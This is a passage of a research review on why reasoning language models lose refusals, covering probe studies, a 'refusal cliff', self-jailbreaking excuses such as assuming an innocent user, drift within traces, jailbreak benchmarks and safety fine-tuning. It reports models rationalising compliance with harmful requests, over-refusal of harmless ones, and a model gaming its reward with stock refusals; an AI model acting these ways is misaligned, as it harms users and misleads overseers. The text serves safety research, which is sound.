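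Low disagreement is limited evidence that later reasoning is unimportant. If the model answered directly from the shortened trace, the result shows only that its answers at each point agreed with one another. The model could still refuse consistently after 20% of the trace and comply consistently at the end.

In a separate experiment, Ri and colleagues looked for such reversals. Three newer models labelled each sentence of a trace as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the traces switched between refusal and compliance at least once. The researchers then sampled 100 answers from just before each switch and 100 from just after it. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the answer. About three-quarters of all switches came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed.

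Significant changes were rare, averaging between 0.09 and 0.19 per trace, or roughly one for every five to eleven traces. Almost all of them moved the answers in the direction the text suggested, so some reasoning about safety does affect the answers as it appears to.

### Writing the trace again

Yamaguchi and colleagues collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, had each of four models write five traces per prompt, and sampled five answers from each trace. For each prompt, they compared the spread of compliance scores across all of a model's 25 answers with the average spread among answers from the same trace.

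If two traces led to opposite outcomes every time, the overall spread would be 0.5 and the spread within each trace would be zero. Smaller groups also tend to have a slightly smaller spread by chance. If each answer were a coin toss unrelated to the trace, the average spread would fall from about 0.49 with 25 answers to 0.43 with five. For many prompts it fell much further, from nearly 0.5 to nearly zero, so the trace must carry information that determines the answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average spread within a trace was only 0.003.

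To find where that information appears, the researchers selected 32 prompts for each of two models, choosing ones whose outcome varied widely between traces but hardly at all within them. After each sentence of a trace, they had the model rewrite the rest ten times. The outcomes usually converged early in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, often after one sentence, and gradually in GPT-OSS-20B.

Small differences in that first sentence could have large effects. For a request about identity theft, the distilled model almost always refused when the trace began with a statement that someone was asking how to commit the crime, with average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.07 for two such openings. When the opening instead framed the question as the model's own problem to solve, the scores were 0.87 and 0.98. A fifth opening also used this framing but scored only 0.18, so the framing doesn't reliably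 predict compliance.

The same openings had broadly similar effects in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the same larger model. Both models may have inherited an association between certain openings and outcomes. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitating another model's traces can teach a model to produce text that looks like deliberation but doesn't serve its purpose. By contrast, GPT-OSS-20B was explicitly trained to reason about safety, but it is also more than twice as large, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

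### The end of the trace

Yin and colleagues instead found the largest change at the end of the trace. They applied their refusal probe to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the trace. In models with poor safety results, the probe's score on harmful requests rose gradually, levelled off, and then collapsed at the fixed tokens that close the trace. This collapse, which they call the refusal cliff, was larger in deeper layers. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3's reasoning models had little or no cliff, and their scores sometimes rose at the end.

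Before the cliff, the poorly aligned models scored about as high as better-aligned models from the same family. Yin and colleagues take this as a sign that the poorly aligned models were heading toward a refusal until something suppressed it at the last moment. When they cut the trace short and made the model answer at once, the cliff shrank and the model refused more often.

They then looked for attention heads that could cause the drop. For head $h$ in layer $i$, they took only what that head adds to the residual stream at the closing tokens, $\Delta h_{i,h}$, and passed it to the probe:

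$$s_{i,h}=w^{\top}\Delta h_{i,h}+b$$

A few attention heads, mostly in deeper layers, pushed the score strongly away from refusal. Disabling 3% of the heads brought harmful compliance below 10%. Beforehand, two of the small DeepSeek models had harmful compliance rates of 31% and 32% on JailbreakBench, one of the test sets.

This intervention is good evidence that the heads affect the answer, but weaker evidence about where they do so. The formula for disabling a head scales down its whole output, not just that at the closing tokens, so disabling the heads could also have changed the trace. A guardrail scored the answers, and it would probably count an incoherent answer as safe. Yin and colleagues removed only 1% or 3% of heads when generating answers because removing many can make the output collapse. They also use the size of the cliff to choose training examples, a method they call Cliff-as-a-Judge.

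### Recognising harm and preparing to refuse

A model may recognise a harmful request without preparing to refuse it. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues measured the two separately. To measure recognition, they trained probes to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. To measure preparation for refusal, they converted the activation $h$ at each layer into scores $z$ for the next word, and compared a set $R$ of words typical of refusals with a set $C$ typical of compliance:

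$$\text{RES}(h)=\log\sum_{r\in R}e^{z_r(h)}-\log\sum_{c\in C}e^{z_c(h)}$$

Refusal writing is how much part of a layer raises this score, and the study reports how much larger that amount is for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Most of the refusal writing came from the MLPs, the networks that sit alongside attention in each layer and process each token separately.

In six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, the probes could detect harm throughout the trace, though less easily in the middle than at the ends. The MLPs wrote refusal only weakly at the three points measured within the trace, then much more strongly just before the answer, where the median was 16.8. With reasoning off, the median at the same point was 13.9, so the increase doesn't depend on the model having written a trace.

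The timing of the jump is partly a result of how it was measured. The next word in the middle of a trace is unlikely to be the opening of a refusal, even if the model is certain to refuse later. Weng and colleagues found the same jump with other word lists, including lists drawn from the models' own answers, but those lists also came from the openings of answers and so share the limitation. The result shows when the model prepares to write a refusal, which could be long after the outcome is fixed.

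An intervention in the same study suggests that the outcome is often fixed by then. Just before the answer to a harmless request, the researchers replaced the output of selected attention layers with the output from a matched harmful request. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B's refusals rose from 11 to 39 in 100, and those of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model rose from 14 to 58. Restoring the original output of selected later MLPs lowered refusals to 14 and 16 in 100, respectively, which supports the idea that MLPs turn recognition into refusal.

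With reasoning on, the same kind of replacement raised refusals only from 7 to 9 in Qwen3-8B and from 8 to 9 in the Gemma model. By the end of a trace, the model can read its own reasoning about the request, and that text may affect the answer more than a change to its activations at one position. The researchers chose the layers separately for each mode, so the comparison isn't exact, but the start of the answer appears to matter much less once the model has written a trace.

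### How far the findings conflict

These studies seem to disagree partly because they compare different things.

| Study | What it compares | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Yang, Yu and colleagues | A reasoning model and a chat model on the same requests | Drop at the first token of the trace |
| Ri and colleagues | Refused and answered prompts in one model | Clear difference at the first token |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Different traces for one prompt | First sentence in one model, gradual in another |
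| Yin and colleagues | Each token with examples of refusals and ordinary replies | Drop at the closing tokens |
| Weng and colleagues | Harmful and harmless requests in one model | Rise just before the answer |

The choice of models can't explain all the differences, because the first four studies all include DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. In supplementary tests by Ri and colleagues, this model's activations separated refused from answered prompts well at the first token, less well in the middle of the trace, and well again at the end. Eight other models had the same pattern.

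That pattern is compatible with a refusal cliff. Suppose the probe's score collapses at the end only when the model is about to comply. The average score across harmful requests would then fall, most steeply in the models that comply most, while the gap in scores between refused and answered requests would grow. In that case, the cliff would be the point where the probe detects an outcome that was settled earlier. Plotting the scores for refused and answered requests separately would test this.

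Findings about the middle of the trace are harder to reconcile. Yang, Yu and colleagues find a weak refusal signal once the distilled model starts writing, whereas Yin and colleagues find a strong one until the closing tokens. The second result may depend on their probe, which they trained only on the final tokens of refusals and everyday replies. They did not train it to distinguish a trace that discusses a crime in order to refuse from one that discusses it in order to help. Its steady score in mid-trace may therefore reflect only the recognition of harm that Weng and colleagues also detected there.

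A similar difference in samples probably explains the differing results for GPT-OSS-20B. Ri and colleagues found that its outcomes mostly settled early across a large collection of prompts, while Yamaguchi and colleagues found gradual change in 32 prompts selected because different traces led to different outcomes. Both findings can be right if the trace decides the outcome in only a minority of cases.

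Some refusals may still fail at the end. *Chain of Risk* describes "escape" cases, in which harmless-looking reasoning comes before an unsafe answer, and "leak" cases, in which unsafe reasoning comes before an answer that looks safe. Escape cases fit a late loss of refusal, although the reasoning could also never have addressed safety.

The evidence suggests that, for most requests in open models of this size, whether the model refuses is settled early in the trace. Experiments that rewrite or cut the trace are more direct evidence of this than probe scores because they measure the model's final answer. The cliff looks more like a consequence of that early outcome than its cause, but confirming this would require an experiment that changes only the closing tokens.

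### How length can matter if outcomes settle early

If the outcome usually settles in the first fifth of a trace, the rest should make little difference. Consistent with this, Wu, Xiang and colleagues found that refusal rates stayed level from 100 to 16,000 tokens of reasoning. When Ri and colleagues forced models to continue past the point where they would have stopped, harmful compliance and over-refusal barely changed.

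The effect of input length is separate from that of trace length, because the model reads all of the input before it writes the trace. The signal that predicts whether the model will refuse appears in the last few tokens of the prompt. Padding can weaken the request's influence on those tokens, through dilution, position or unfamiliar length, and the model then begins its trace in a state that already favours compliance. Input length could therefore still affect refusal even if the outcome is settled early.

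Unrelated reasoning could also affect refusal before the outcome settles. In the puzzle experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the model works on a long harmless problem before it turns to the harmful request. The first fifth of their longest puzzle trace, which has 47,000 tokens, is 9,400 tokens, compared with 100 in a 500-token trace, and none of those 9,400 need concern the request. Ri and colleagues often used disguised prompts, but these didn't require long unrelated work first, so their finding can't be applied to long puzzle traces. In those traces, the model may settle the outcome only after the refusal signal has gradually weakened, as Zhao and colleagues measured.

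Rewriting a puzzle trace from several points would show whether this happens. If the refusal rate held steady during the puzzle and changed only when the model turned to the request, the content of that later reasoning would matter most. If the rate fell steadily during the puzzle, length would be a more likely cause. The experiment would also need puzzles of different lengths but similar difficulty.

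Reasoning of ordinary length has some effect on refusal. When Ri and colleagues made models answer after only part of their natural trace, most complied with fewer harmful requests and refused more harmless ones than after the full trace. GPT-OSS-20B instead refused more of both kinds as it reasoned for longer. Switching reasoning off changed the usual outcome for 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. No model improved on both harmful and harmless requests when it reasoned, so reasoning seems to have changed how willing these models were to answer in general, without making them better at telling the two apart.

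Reversals within a trace are rare, but they could also add up as traces grow longer. If a model significantly changed course once per ten traces on average, and the number of changes rose in proportion to length, a trace ten times as long would have about one. Refusal rates stayed level under fixed token budgets, which is evidence against a large effect, though changes towards refusal and towards compliance could cancel out.

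If the early part of the trace determines whether a model refuses, this could explain why harmful answers followed longer traces in Yang's *The Cost of Thinking*. Complying would have made the trace longer, and the extra length need not have weakened refusal.

### Testing the early steps with reminders

If the first steps of a trace determine how the rest of it goes, correcting those steps should be enough to keep it safe. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty et al., 2026) tests this with a method called SafeThink in six open models that reason about images as well as text. SafeThink uses a guardrail to score each step of the trace. When a step scores below a safety threshold, SafeThink discards it, inserts the words "Wait, think safely" and has the model write a new step.

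On disguised harmful requests, the full method reduced LlamaV-o1's harmful compliance from 63.3% to 5.7% and R1-Onevision's from 69.1% to 5.7%, on two different benchmarks. The researchers then limited corrections to the first few steps. Compliance fell steeply within three steps in all three models tested this way, and later corrections added little.

Reminders that mentioned safety raised the reasoning above the safety threshold, but phrases such as "Wait, think again" did not, so interrupting the model and making it reconsider was not enough. The one-token experiment, which used different models, lacked this comparison. Without a reminder, even the safest of 20 candidate steps stayed below the threshold, whereas two candidates were enough with the safety reminder. The models could still produce safe reasoning, but they were very unlikely to do so without a reminder.

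These results show that early corrections are sufficient, but not whether later ones would also work. Ghosal and colleagues varied the step at which corrections stopped, but always allowed them from the beginning. Starting them at the fourth or tenth step would test whether late corrections are effective. Their measure also counts harmful text in either the trace or the answer, so discarding unsafe early steps lowers the score directly, as well as through any effect on the answer.

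Accuracy on MathVista, a set of math problems with images, hardly changed, falling from 65.2% to 65.0% in one comparison. This is a weak test of over-refusal because SafeThink intervenes only when the guardrail detects a safety problem, and math questions should seldom trigger it. Harmless requests that sound dangerous would be a better test.

Ri and colleagues ran such a test on other reminders. One puts a sentence about safety at the start of every trace. Another inserts a question about possible harm, up to three times per trace, when the model suddenly becomes more certain of its next words. In the table, the first percentage is harmful compliance and the second is over-refusal.

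| Model | No reminder | Sentence at the start | Question during the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 / 6.0 | 68.2 / 13.5 | 80.8 / 11.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 / 21.2 | 30.7 / 49.1 | 32.5 / 44.9 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 / 38.5 | 31.9 / 71.9 | 33.3 / 70.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 / 44.9 | 22.5 / 48.8 | 21.3 / 49.2 |

Both reminders reduced harmful compliance and raised over-refusal in every model. Placing the reminder at the start was clearly better only in Qwen3-8B. This is some evidence against the idea that only the very first words matter, though the question may also have appeared early in many traces. In most cases, the reminders reduced the number of significant changes of course. They seem to have worked mainly by making refusal more likely from the outset rather than by prompting more careful judgement.

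Reading the model's internal signals before adding a reminder could reduce this drawback. Weng and colleagues built a system called Sentinel that measures how strongly the model recognizes harm and prepares to refuse, after it has read the request but before it writes anything. A classifier uses these two signals to predict whether the request is harmful and whether the model will comply. Sentinel then appends to the request a safety reminder, a reminder to be helpful, both, or neither.

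The tests covered eight models without reasoning traces. The harmful requests had all succeeded before, and the over-refusal test used harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Method | Harmful compliance | Refusal of ordinary requests | Refusal of previously refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 96.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
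| Safety reminder | 30.5 | 2.9 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness reminder | 68.2 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| Sentinel, recognition only | 39.9 | 0.0 | 74.3 |
| Sentinel, preparation only | 37.2 | 0.3 | 67.5 |
| Sentinel, both signals | 35.2 | 0.1 | 55.7 |

Using both signals worked better than using either alone, which supports the distinction between recognising harm and preparing to refuse. The fixed safety reminder still stopped slightly more of the harmful answers, but most of the over-refusals remained.

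The helpfulness reminder reduced harmful compliance by 28 points, even though it encouraged the model to answer. Many of these requests relied on precise wording, and adding almost any text after them may disrupt the attack. Testing a neutral sentence of the same length would show how much of Sentinel's 61-point reduction comes from choosing the right reminder. The test shows that useful signals exist before the answer begins, but because the models wrote no reasoning traces, it doesn't show whether those signals would last through a long one.

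## Reasoning that talks the model into complying

Safety reminders can steer a reasoning trace toward refusal, but a model's own reasoning can lead it to comply. A model may note that a request is illegal, then suppose that the user is a security researcher or that the question is for a story, and answer it. If such excuses weaken refusal, a longer trace is riskier mainly because it gives the model more chances to write one. If dilution is the cause instead, any text of the same length should weaken refusal equally, with or without excuses.

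### Excuses after harmless training

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) tested nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models had learned to reason from harmless material, mostly mathematics, science and code. Before this training, they fulfilled fewer than 5% of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT; afterward, they fulfilled 60% to 95%. GPT-5 scored each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the study counted any score above 1 as harmful, even if the answer contained only one useful detail. Yong and Bach fixed every trace at 500 tokens, so refusals can evidently fail without a long trace.

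GPT-5 also labelled the sentences in each trace that argued for answering despite the harm. In these sentences, the model assumed an innocent motive or a fictional setting, or imagined a good outcome or a country where the act is legal. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. On 250 hand-labelled traces, GPT-5 found 93% of those with such sentences, and 94% of the traces it flagged did contain them. Depending on the model, self-jailbreaking occurred in 20% to 60% of the cases that ended in a harmful answer.

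These shares limit how much the excuses can explain. Suppose a model complies with 80% of harmful requests and writes an excuse in 60% of those cases. Even if removing the excuses led to a refusal in all of those cases, the model would still comply with 32% of the requests. If only 20% of the cases contained an excuse, it would still comply with 64%. Both figures are far above the starting models' compliance rate of 5%. Yong and Bach accept that other mechanisms probably contribute.

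The models don't seem to have copied their excuses from the training data. One of them, s1.1-7B, learned from only about 1,000 problems, and Yong and Bach found none of the phrases common in these excuses, such as "maybe the user", in that data.

In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model also wrote in its trace that the request was harmful or illegal. The definition partly accounts for that figure, because the instructions to GPT-5 described an excuse as something a model writes when it understands the harm. In a separate test, three of the models classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe, but all the requests were harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* provides better evidence, because its probes could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones throughout the trace.

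### What an excuse changes inside the model

Yong and Bach looked for two directions in a model's activations, one for compliance and one for perceived harm. They gave the model opposing instructions, such as to always help or always decline, and compared its average activations under each. The two directions were nearly independent, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

They then took 102 hand-labelled cases of self-jailbreaking, kept everything before the sentence containing the excuse, and had the model rewrite that sentence until it was no longer an excuse. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived harm score by 2.9. The rewritten sentences changed compliance by only −0.2 and perceived harm by only +0.1. Excuses that assumed an innocent motive lowered perceived harm the most, by 4.1, and excuses that treated the request as hypothetical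 raised compliance the most, by 4.4.

This is a good control because the request and the earlier reasoning are identical in both versions. But it measures activations, and a sentence that describes the user as a student might lower perceived harm just because it describes a less harmful situation. Continuing the reasoning from both versions and counting the refusals would show whether the excuse changed how often the model refused.

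A steering experiment did measure the answers. Without steering, about 90% of them gave an accurate outline of how to carry out the request. When Yong and Bach steered the activations towards perceived harm just after the excuse, stronger steering led to more refusals. The model could therefore still refuse after writing an excuse. This doesn't prove that the excuse caused the compliance, because the same steering might produce refusals in a trace with no excuse.

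The model may also have been inclined to comply before it wrote anything. At the last token of the prompt, s1.1-7B already had a much higher compliance score than the Qwen model it came from. Its excuses could result from that tendency as well as contribute to the harmful answer, which would fit the evidence that outcomes are often determined early.

A retraining experiment supports this reading. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with 50 extra examples that reason from a written safety policy to a refusal. Its harmful compliance fell from 80.2% to 4.9% on StrongREJECT, and from 90.7% to 19.7% on the disguised requests in WildJailbreak. The same retraining lowered a Llama model's compliance on StrongREJECT from 81.7% to 8.1%. The retrained s1.1-7B kept its accuracy on mathematics and science, though those tests don't measure over-refusal.

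About 37% of the retrained model's safe responses still had excuses in their traces, so an excuse is not enough to make a model comply. The retrained model's compliance score had also fallen, so the extra examples seem to have reduced its tendency to comply more than its tendency to make excuses.

Excuses can also have an effect outside the trace. When Yong and Bach put sentences from s1.1-7B's traces into the prompt, safety-trained chat models from three families complied more often. Neutral sentences of the same length would have been a useful control, because adding any text might weaken refusal somewhat.

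### Recognising harm and answering anyway

*When Models Outthink Their Safety* divides each reasoning trace into three stages: noticing a risk, analysing it, and deciding how to respond. A guardrail model classified the answers to 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts as safe or unsafe, and another model checked whether the first stage had identified the risk. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases, the trace identified the risk but the model answered anyway. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 93.7%.

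These models evidently do notice the harm in most of the harmful requests they comply with. But the figures don't show that later reasoning overturned a decision to refuse, because a model that mentions a risk in nearly every trace will also mention it in nearly every trace that ends in compliance. A useful comparison would be the share of refused requests in which the model noticed the risk.

The researchers also sorted the cases by how the model went from identifying the risk to answering. In 57% to 59% of them, depending on the model, it concluded that adding a warning would be enough. In 37% to 41%, it reinterpreted the user's aim as innocent, and in the remaining 2% to 5%, it was confused by the prompt's logic.

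Only the reinterpretations closely match the excuses that Yong and Bach describe. For DeepSeek-R1, they account for about 38% of all unsafe answers (41% of 93.7%), which is within Yong and Bach's range of 20% to 60%. Some of these reinterpretations may come from the prompts, because WildJailbreak includes requests that already offer a harmless-sounding setting. A model that plans a warning hasn't reinterpreted the request. It may have learned that a disclaimer makes a harmful answer acceptable, in which case removing excuses from its trace would do little.

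Two human experts largely agreed with the automated labels, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.89.

### Heads that attend to an empty trace

A model could also resist bad reasoning by paying less attention to it. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, report attention heads that seem to support refusal in this way. They first compared four sizes of Qwen3 model with reasoning on and off, and all four gave more harmful answers with it on. The rate of harmful answers rose from 9.8% to 15.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 7.6% to 23.1% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

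When a user switches reasoning off, Qwen3's chat format inserts an empty trace, which has only blank lines between its opening and closing markers. Yan and colleagues found heads in Qwen3-4B that attended strongly to this blank space as the model produced its first token. With reasoning on, the example head they show attended instead to the token that introduces the assistant's turn. They conclude that these heads help the model refuse by drawing it away from rationalisation. With reasoning off, removing these heads lowered a refusal score more than removing random heads did.

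However, the comparison is flawed because, with reasoning on, the first generated token appears to be the start of the trace, so there is no reasoning yet for the heads to attend to. The result shows that the heads use the blank space when it exists, perhaps to gather information about the request, but it doesn't show that they fail to attend to a trace the model has already written. Measuring their attention at the first token of the answer, in both refused and fulfilled requests, would test that. The refusal score also came from a probe, so it is unknown how removing the heads affects the model's actual answers.

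Attending less to the trace wouldn't always help. In the steering experiments by Yang, Meier and colleagues, the model's original traces helped it keep refusing, perhaps because they tended to stress ethical reasons to refuse.

A training experiment by Yan and colleagues provides better evidence about content. They fine-tuned eight models on long worked solutions to school mathematics problems. One version of the solutions contained lazy habits, such as only trying to confirm a first idea or following only part of the instructions. An editing model had removed those habits from the other version. The two versions were similar in length, and neither contained anything harmful.

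Training on solutions with the lazy habits raised the rate of harmful answers by about 15 points on average, compared with about 2 points for cleaned solutions without those habits. With the cleaned solutions, the rate fell in five of the eight models but rose by 29 points in Mixtral-8x7B. In the small OLMo2-1B, the rate hardly changed with either set of solutions. Training on the same kind of questions with answers that only copied earlier text had almost no effect.

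This experiment shows that harmless reasoning data can weaken refusal by different amounts, depending on the habits they teach. It doesn't show how a long trace affects a model's response to a harmful request, because the length in question is that of the training examples. Yan and colleagues also found that switching off neurons important for safety reduced accuracy in mathematics more than switching off random ones. Some reasoning training may therefore damage refusal directly, even when the trace contains no excuse for complying.

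### Small deviations that grow

If a model builds on its own earlier mistakes, a small excuse could lead to a larger one. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) call this the snowball effect in *AdvChain*. They collected reasoning traces from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model and a safety-trained version of it, and had GPT-4o score each step from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (clearly harmful). On harmful WildJailbreak prompts, the average score often started below 1.5 and passed 4 by the final steps.

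The reasoning drifted in a similar way on harmless prompts that the models ended up refusing. GPT-4o scored how helpful each step was. The average score started above 4.5 and often fell below 2 in the second half of the trace, as small doubts turned into a refusal.

The way Zhu and colleagues chose the traces explains part of this pattern. For harmful prompts, they kept only traces that began safely and ended in a harmful answer, so the scores were almost bound to rise. Nor does a smooth average mean that individual traces changed gradually. Suppose each trace jumps once from a score of 1 to a score of 5, at a random point. If $x$ is the position in the trace, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, the average score is

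$$\bar{s}(x)=1+4x$$

The average would be 1.4 a tenth of the way through and 4.6 nine-tenths of the way through, even though no trace had drifted. Plotting individual traces would show whether the deviations really grow. Zhu and colleagues also rescaled all traces to the same length, so their curves don't show whether longer traces go wrong more often.

In a second, more direct test of the effect of a deviation, Zhu and colleagues took 150 traces that had led the DeepSeek model to refuse and had another model rewrite them to turn towards compliance. When the DeepSeek model continued from the rewritten traces, it gave harmful answers in 75% of cases. Qwen3-4B did so in 30%, perhaps partly because another model's reasoning influenced it less. Teaching the models to correct such deviations reduced both figures to about 9%. The content of a trace can clearly reverse a refusal, although this experiment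 also lacked a neutral insertion of the same length for comparison.

### What each explanation predicts

The snowball effect makes a prediction about trace length. Suppose that at each sentence, a model heading for refusal has a chance $a$ of talking itself into complying, and a model heading for compliance has a chance $b$ of correcting itself. If it starts out heading for refusal, its chance of heading for compliance after $n$ sentences is

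$$c_n=\frac{a}{a+b}\left[1-(1-a-b)^n\right]$$

With $a$ at 1% and no correction, the chance is 7% after seven sentences and almost 100% after 1,000. At about 15 tokens per sentence, that is roughly the range from 100 to 16,000 tokens over which Wu, Xiang and colleagues found that refusal rates stayed level. Their result is therefore evidence against a snowball effect without correction.

Correction could keep the compliance rate level. With $a$ at 15% and $b$ at 35%, compliance is about 30% at both lengths, close to what they measured for Qwen3-8B. But the model would have to change course often, and Ri and colleagues found that changes large enough to affect the answer were rare. It seems more likely that most excuses that matter come early and the model then sticks to the result.

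Removing excuses from the trace should also have very different effects under the two explanations. If a 50-token request is followed by a 500-token trace, and each request token has an attention score 3 points higher than each trace token, the request receives about 67% of the attention. Deleting two 15-token excuses raises that share only to 68%, so under dilution the deletion should hardly matter. If the excuses caused the compliance, deleting them should often restore the refusal.

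When a model complies after a trace full of excuses, researchers can change the trace and make the model answer at once. The table shows what the model should then do. The last column covers the possibility that the model was willing to comply before it began to reason.

| Trace | If excuses decide | If dilution decides | If earlier willingness decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excuses replaced by neutral sentences | Refuses | Complies | Complies |
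| Harmless filler of the same length | Refuses | Complies | Complies |
| No trace | Refuses | Refuses | Complies |

Real models will probably show a mixture. Dilution could also make an excuse more persuasive by reducing the influence of the request's own wording.

### Which experiments separate them

Most comparisons of long and short traces can't separate the effects of excuses and dilution because they change both at once. When *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* capped traces at fewer tokens, the cap removed both competing text and potential excuses. Yong and Bach argue that models are safer with reasoning off because they can't write excuses, but dilution could also explain the improvement. Wu, Xiong and colleagues measured attention but didn't compare the models' reasoning with filler of equal length, so their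 results can't separate the two effects either.

The next table lists the experiments that come closer.

| Experiment | What varied | Similar lengths? | Final answers scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamaguchi and colleagues, opening sentences | First sentence of the trace | Yes | Yes |
| Yang, Meier and colleagues, swapped traces | Whole trace | Not controlled | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues, rewritten traces | Part of the trace | Not controlled | Yes |
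| Yong and Bach, replaced excuses | One sentence | Roughly | No |
| Yan and colleagues, edited solutions | Habits in the training traces | Yes | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues, puzzle traces | Amount of unrelated reasoning | No | No |

The opening sentences are the clearest evidence that content matters independently of length. Openings of similar length led to opposite outcomes for the same identity-theft request, which dilution can't explain. But the openings that led to compliance contained no excuse, so they don't show that innocent assumptions are the content that matters.

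Traces written under steering often led to compliance by themselves when swapped in for the originals. They also tended to leave out the originals' ethical arguments, but Yang, Meier and colleagues didn't test the effect of removing those arguments alone. A trace may lead to compliance because it lacks reasons to refuse, even if it offers no reason to comply.

The puzzle traces are the hardest result to explain by self-justification. They work through a harmless problem and contain no justification for answering the harmful request, yet the refusal signal weakened as they grew longer. Dilution could explain this, although the signal may have been low only because the model hadn't yet started reasoning about the request.

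## Training fixes and what each one repairs

Retraining can restore lost refusals, but a method that repairs one cause may do nothing about another. For instance, a model that learns to begin its trace with a safety check could still miss a harmful request in the middle of a long document. Most published methods address what a model writes in a trace of ordinary length. They have rarely been tested on very long traces or padded inputs, so good results don't show that refusals would hold up as length grows.

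Many of the tests use R1-7B and R1-8B, DeepSeek's small reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Their refusals were weak to begin with, so gains may be smaller in models that already refuse well.

### Learning to reason from a safety policy

Yong and Bach restored most of a model's refusals with 50 examples that reason from a written policy to a refusal. The STAR-1 dataset uses the same idea with 1,000 examples. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, the developers gave a model the safety policy along with each prompt, had it write a safe trace, and verified the reasoning. For SafeChain, another dataset, a strong model writes several responses to each prompt without a policy step, and a safety classifier filters them. Both methods then use supervised fine-tuning to make the selected traces and answers more likely.

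Zhu and colleagues trained R1-7B separately on 1,000 examples each from STAR-1 and SafeChain. Harmful compliance on StrongREJECT fell from 45% to 6% with STAR-1, but only to 38% with SafeChain. STAR-1's written policy may explain the difference, though the datasets also differ in other ways. Refusals of harmless XSTest requests rose from 16.8% to 42.0% with STAR-1 and to 28.8% with SafeChain.

Two studies report very different results for STAR-1. Yang, Yu and colleagues found that R1-8B complied with 0.3% of StrongREJECT requests after this training, while Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, found that it gave unsafe answers to 23.0% of them. Both studies used the same base model, and its rates before training were similar, at 37% and 42%. But they used different judges, Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o, and may have trained the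 model differently. Over-refusal on XSTest, a side effect of the training, was similar in both studies, reaching about 25% in one and 22% in the other.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment combines written guidelines with reinforcement learning. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) note in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* that the details of the procedure remain undisclosed, so outside researchers can test only the finished models. Fu and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, which had policy training, and found that when it had to infer a harmful aim, it gave fewer safe responses as inputs grew longer. Policy training evidently doesn't remove the effect of a long input, though it may reduce it. Measuring that reduction would require a version of the model without the training.

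Kim and colleagues built an open method, TARS, for a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it lightly on about 3,600 traces from DeepSeek-R1, then applied reinforcement learning with 2,000 prompts, some harmful and some harmless. For a harmful prompt, a moderation service scores the answer from 0 to 1 on several kinds of harm, and the highest score $s$ determines the reward:

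$$r_s=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s<0.1\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For a harmless prompt, the reward depends on how helpful the answer is. In both cases, the model gets no reward unless it opens and closes its trace correctly.

Training needs the harmless prompts because a model can earn the full reward on every harmful prompt by giving the same stock refusal. When Kim and colleagues trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward rose almost to its maximum, responses shrank to about 350 tokens, and the model also refused harmless requests.

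The TARS model gave safe answers 94.5% of the time under an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request, compared with 73.0% after supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. Both figures include only responses in which the model finished its reasoning trace. The training took 5 to 10 hours on four GPUs.

Kim and colleagues' results show how comparing models by trace length can mislead. Models trained on more harmless prompts wrote longer traces and refused less. Someone comparing only the finished models might conclude that long reasoning weakens refusal, when the mix of training prompts had affected both trace length and refusal. The study didn't test long inputs or force models to write long traces.

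### The opening of the trace

Other methods change only the start of the trace. *SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) trained models to begin with "Let's think about safety first" when a prompt is harmful. On harmful prompts, only those eight tokens count towards the training loss, so the model isn't directly trained on what should follow them. R1-8B was also trained on ordinary mathematics problems to protect its reasoning.

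The training took 1.5 minutes for R1-8B, compared with 435 minutes for training on direct refusals and 462 for SafeChain. Harmful compliance on StrongREJECT fell from 37.3% to zero in R1-8B and from 49.2% to 10.4% in R1-7B.

The trained model often repeated the phrase later in its trace, although it had learned to write it only at the start. It used the phrase an average of 1.7 times on StrongREJECT requests and more than eight times under a strong attack. Repetition could help in a long trace, where the opening may be thousands of tokens away by the time the model answers. However, Jeung and colleagues didn't test whether it did by varying the length of the trace or removing the later repetitions.

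The wording of the phrase affects how much mathematics accuracy the model loses. Replacing the phrase with a statement that the request was harmful reduced harmful compliance on another benchmark, BeaverTails, from 7.7% to 2.7%. But accuracy on mathematics problems dropped to 47.6%, compared with 84.0% for the original phrase and 90.4% before training, because the model had started to treat some of the problems as dangerous. A phrase that raises the question of safety without answering it makes it easier for the model to continue.

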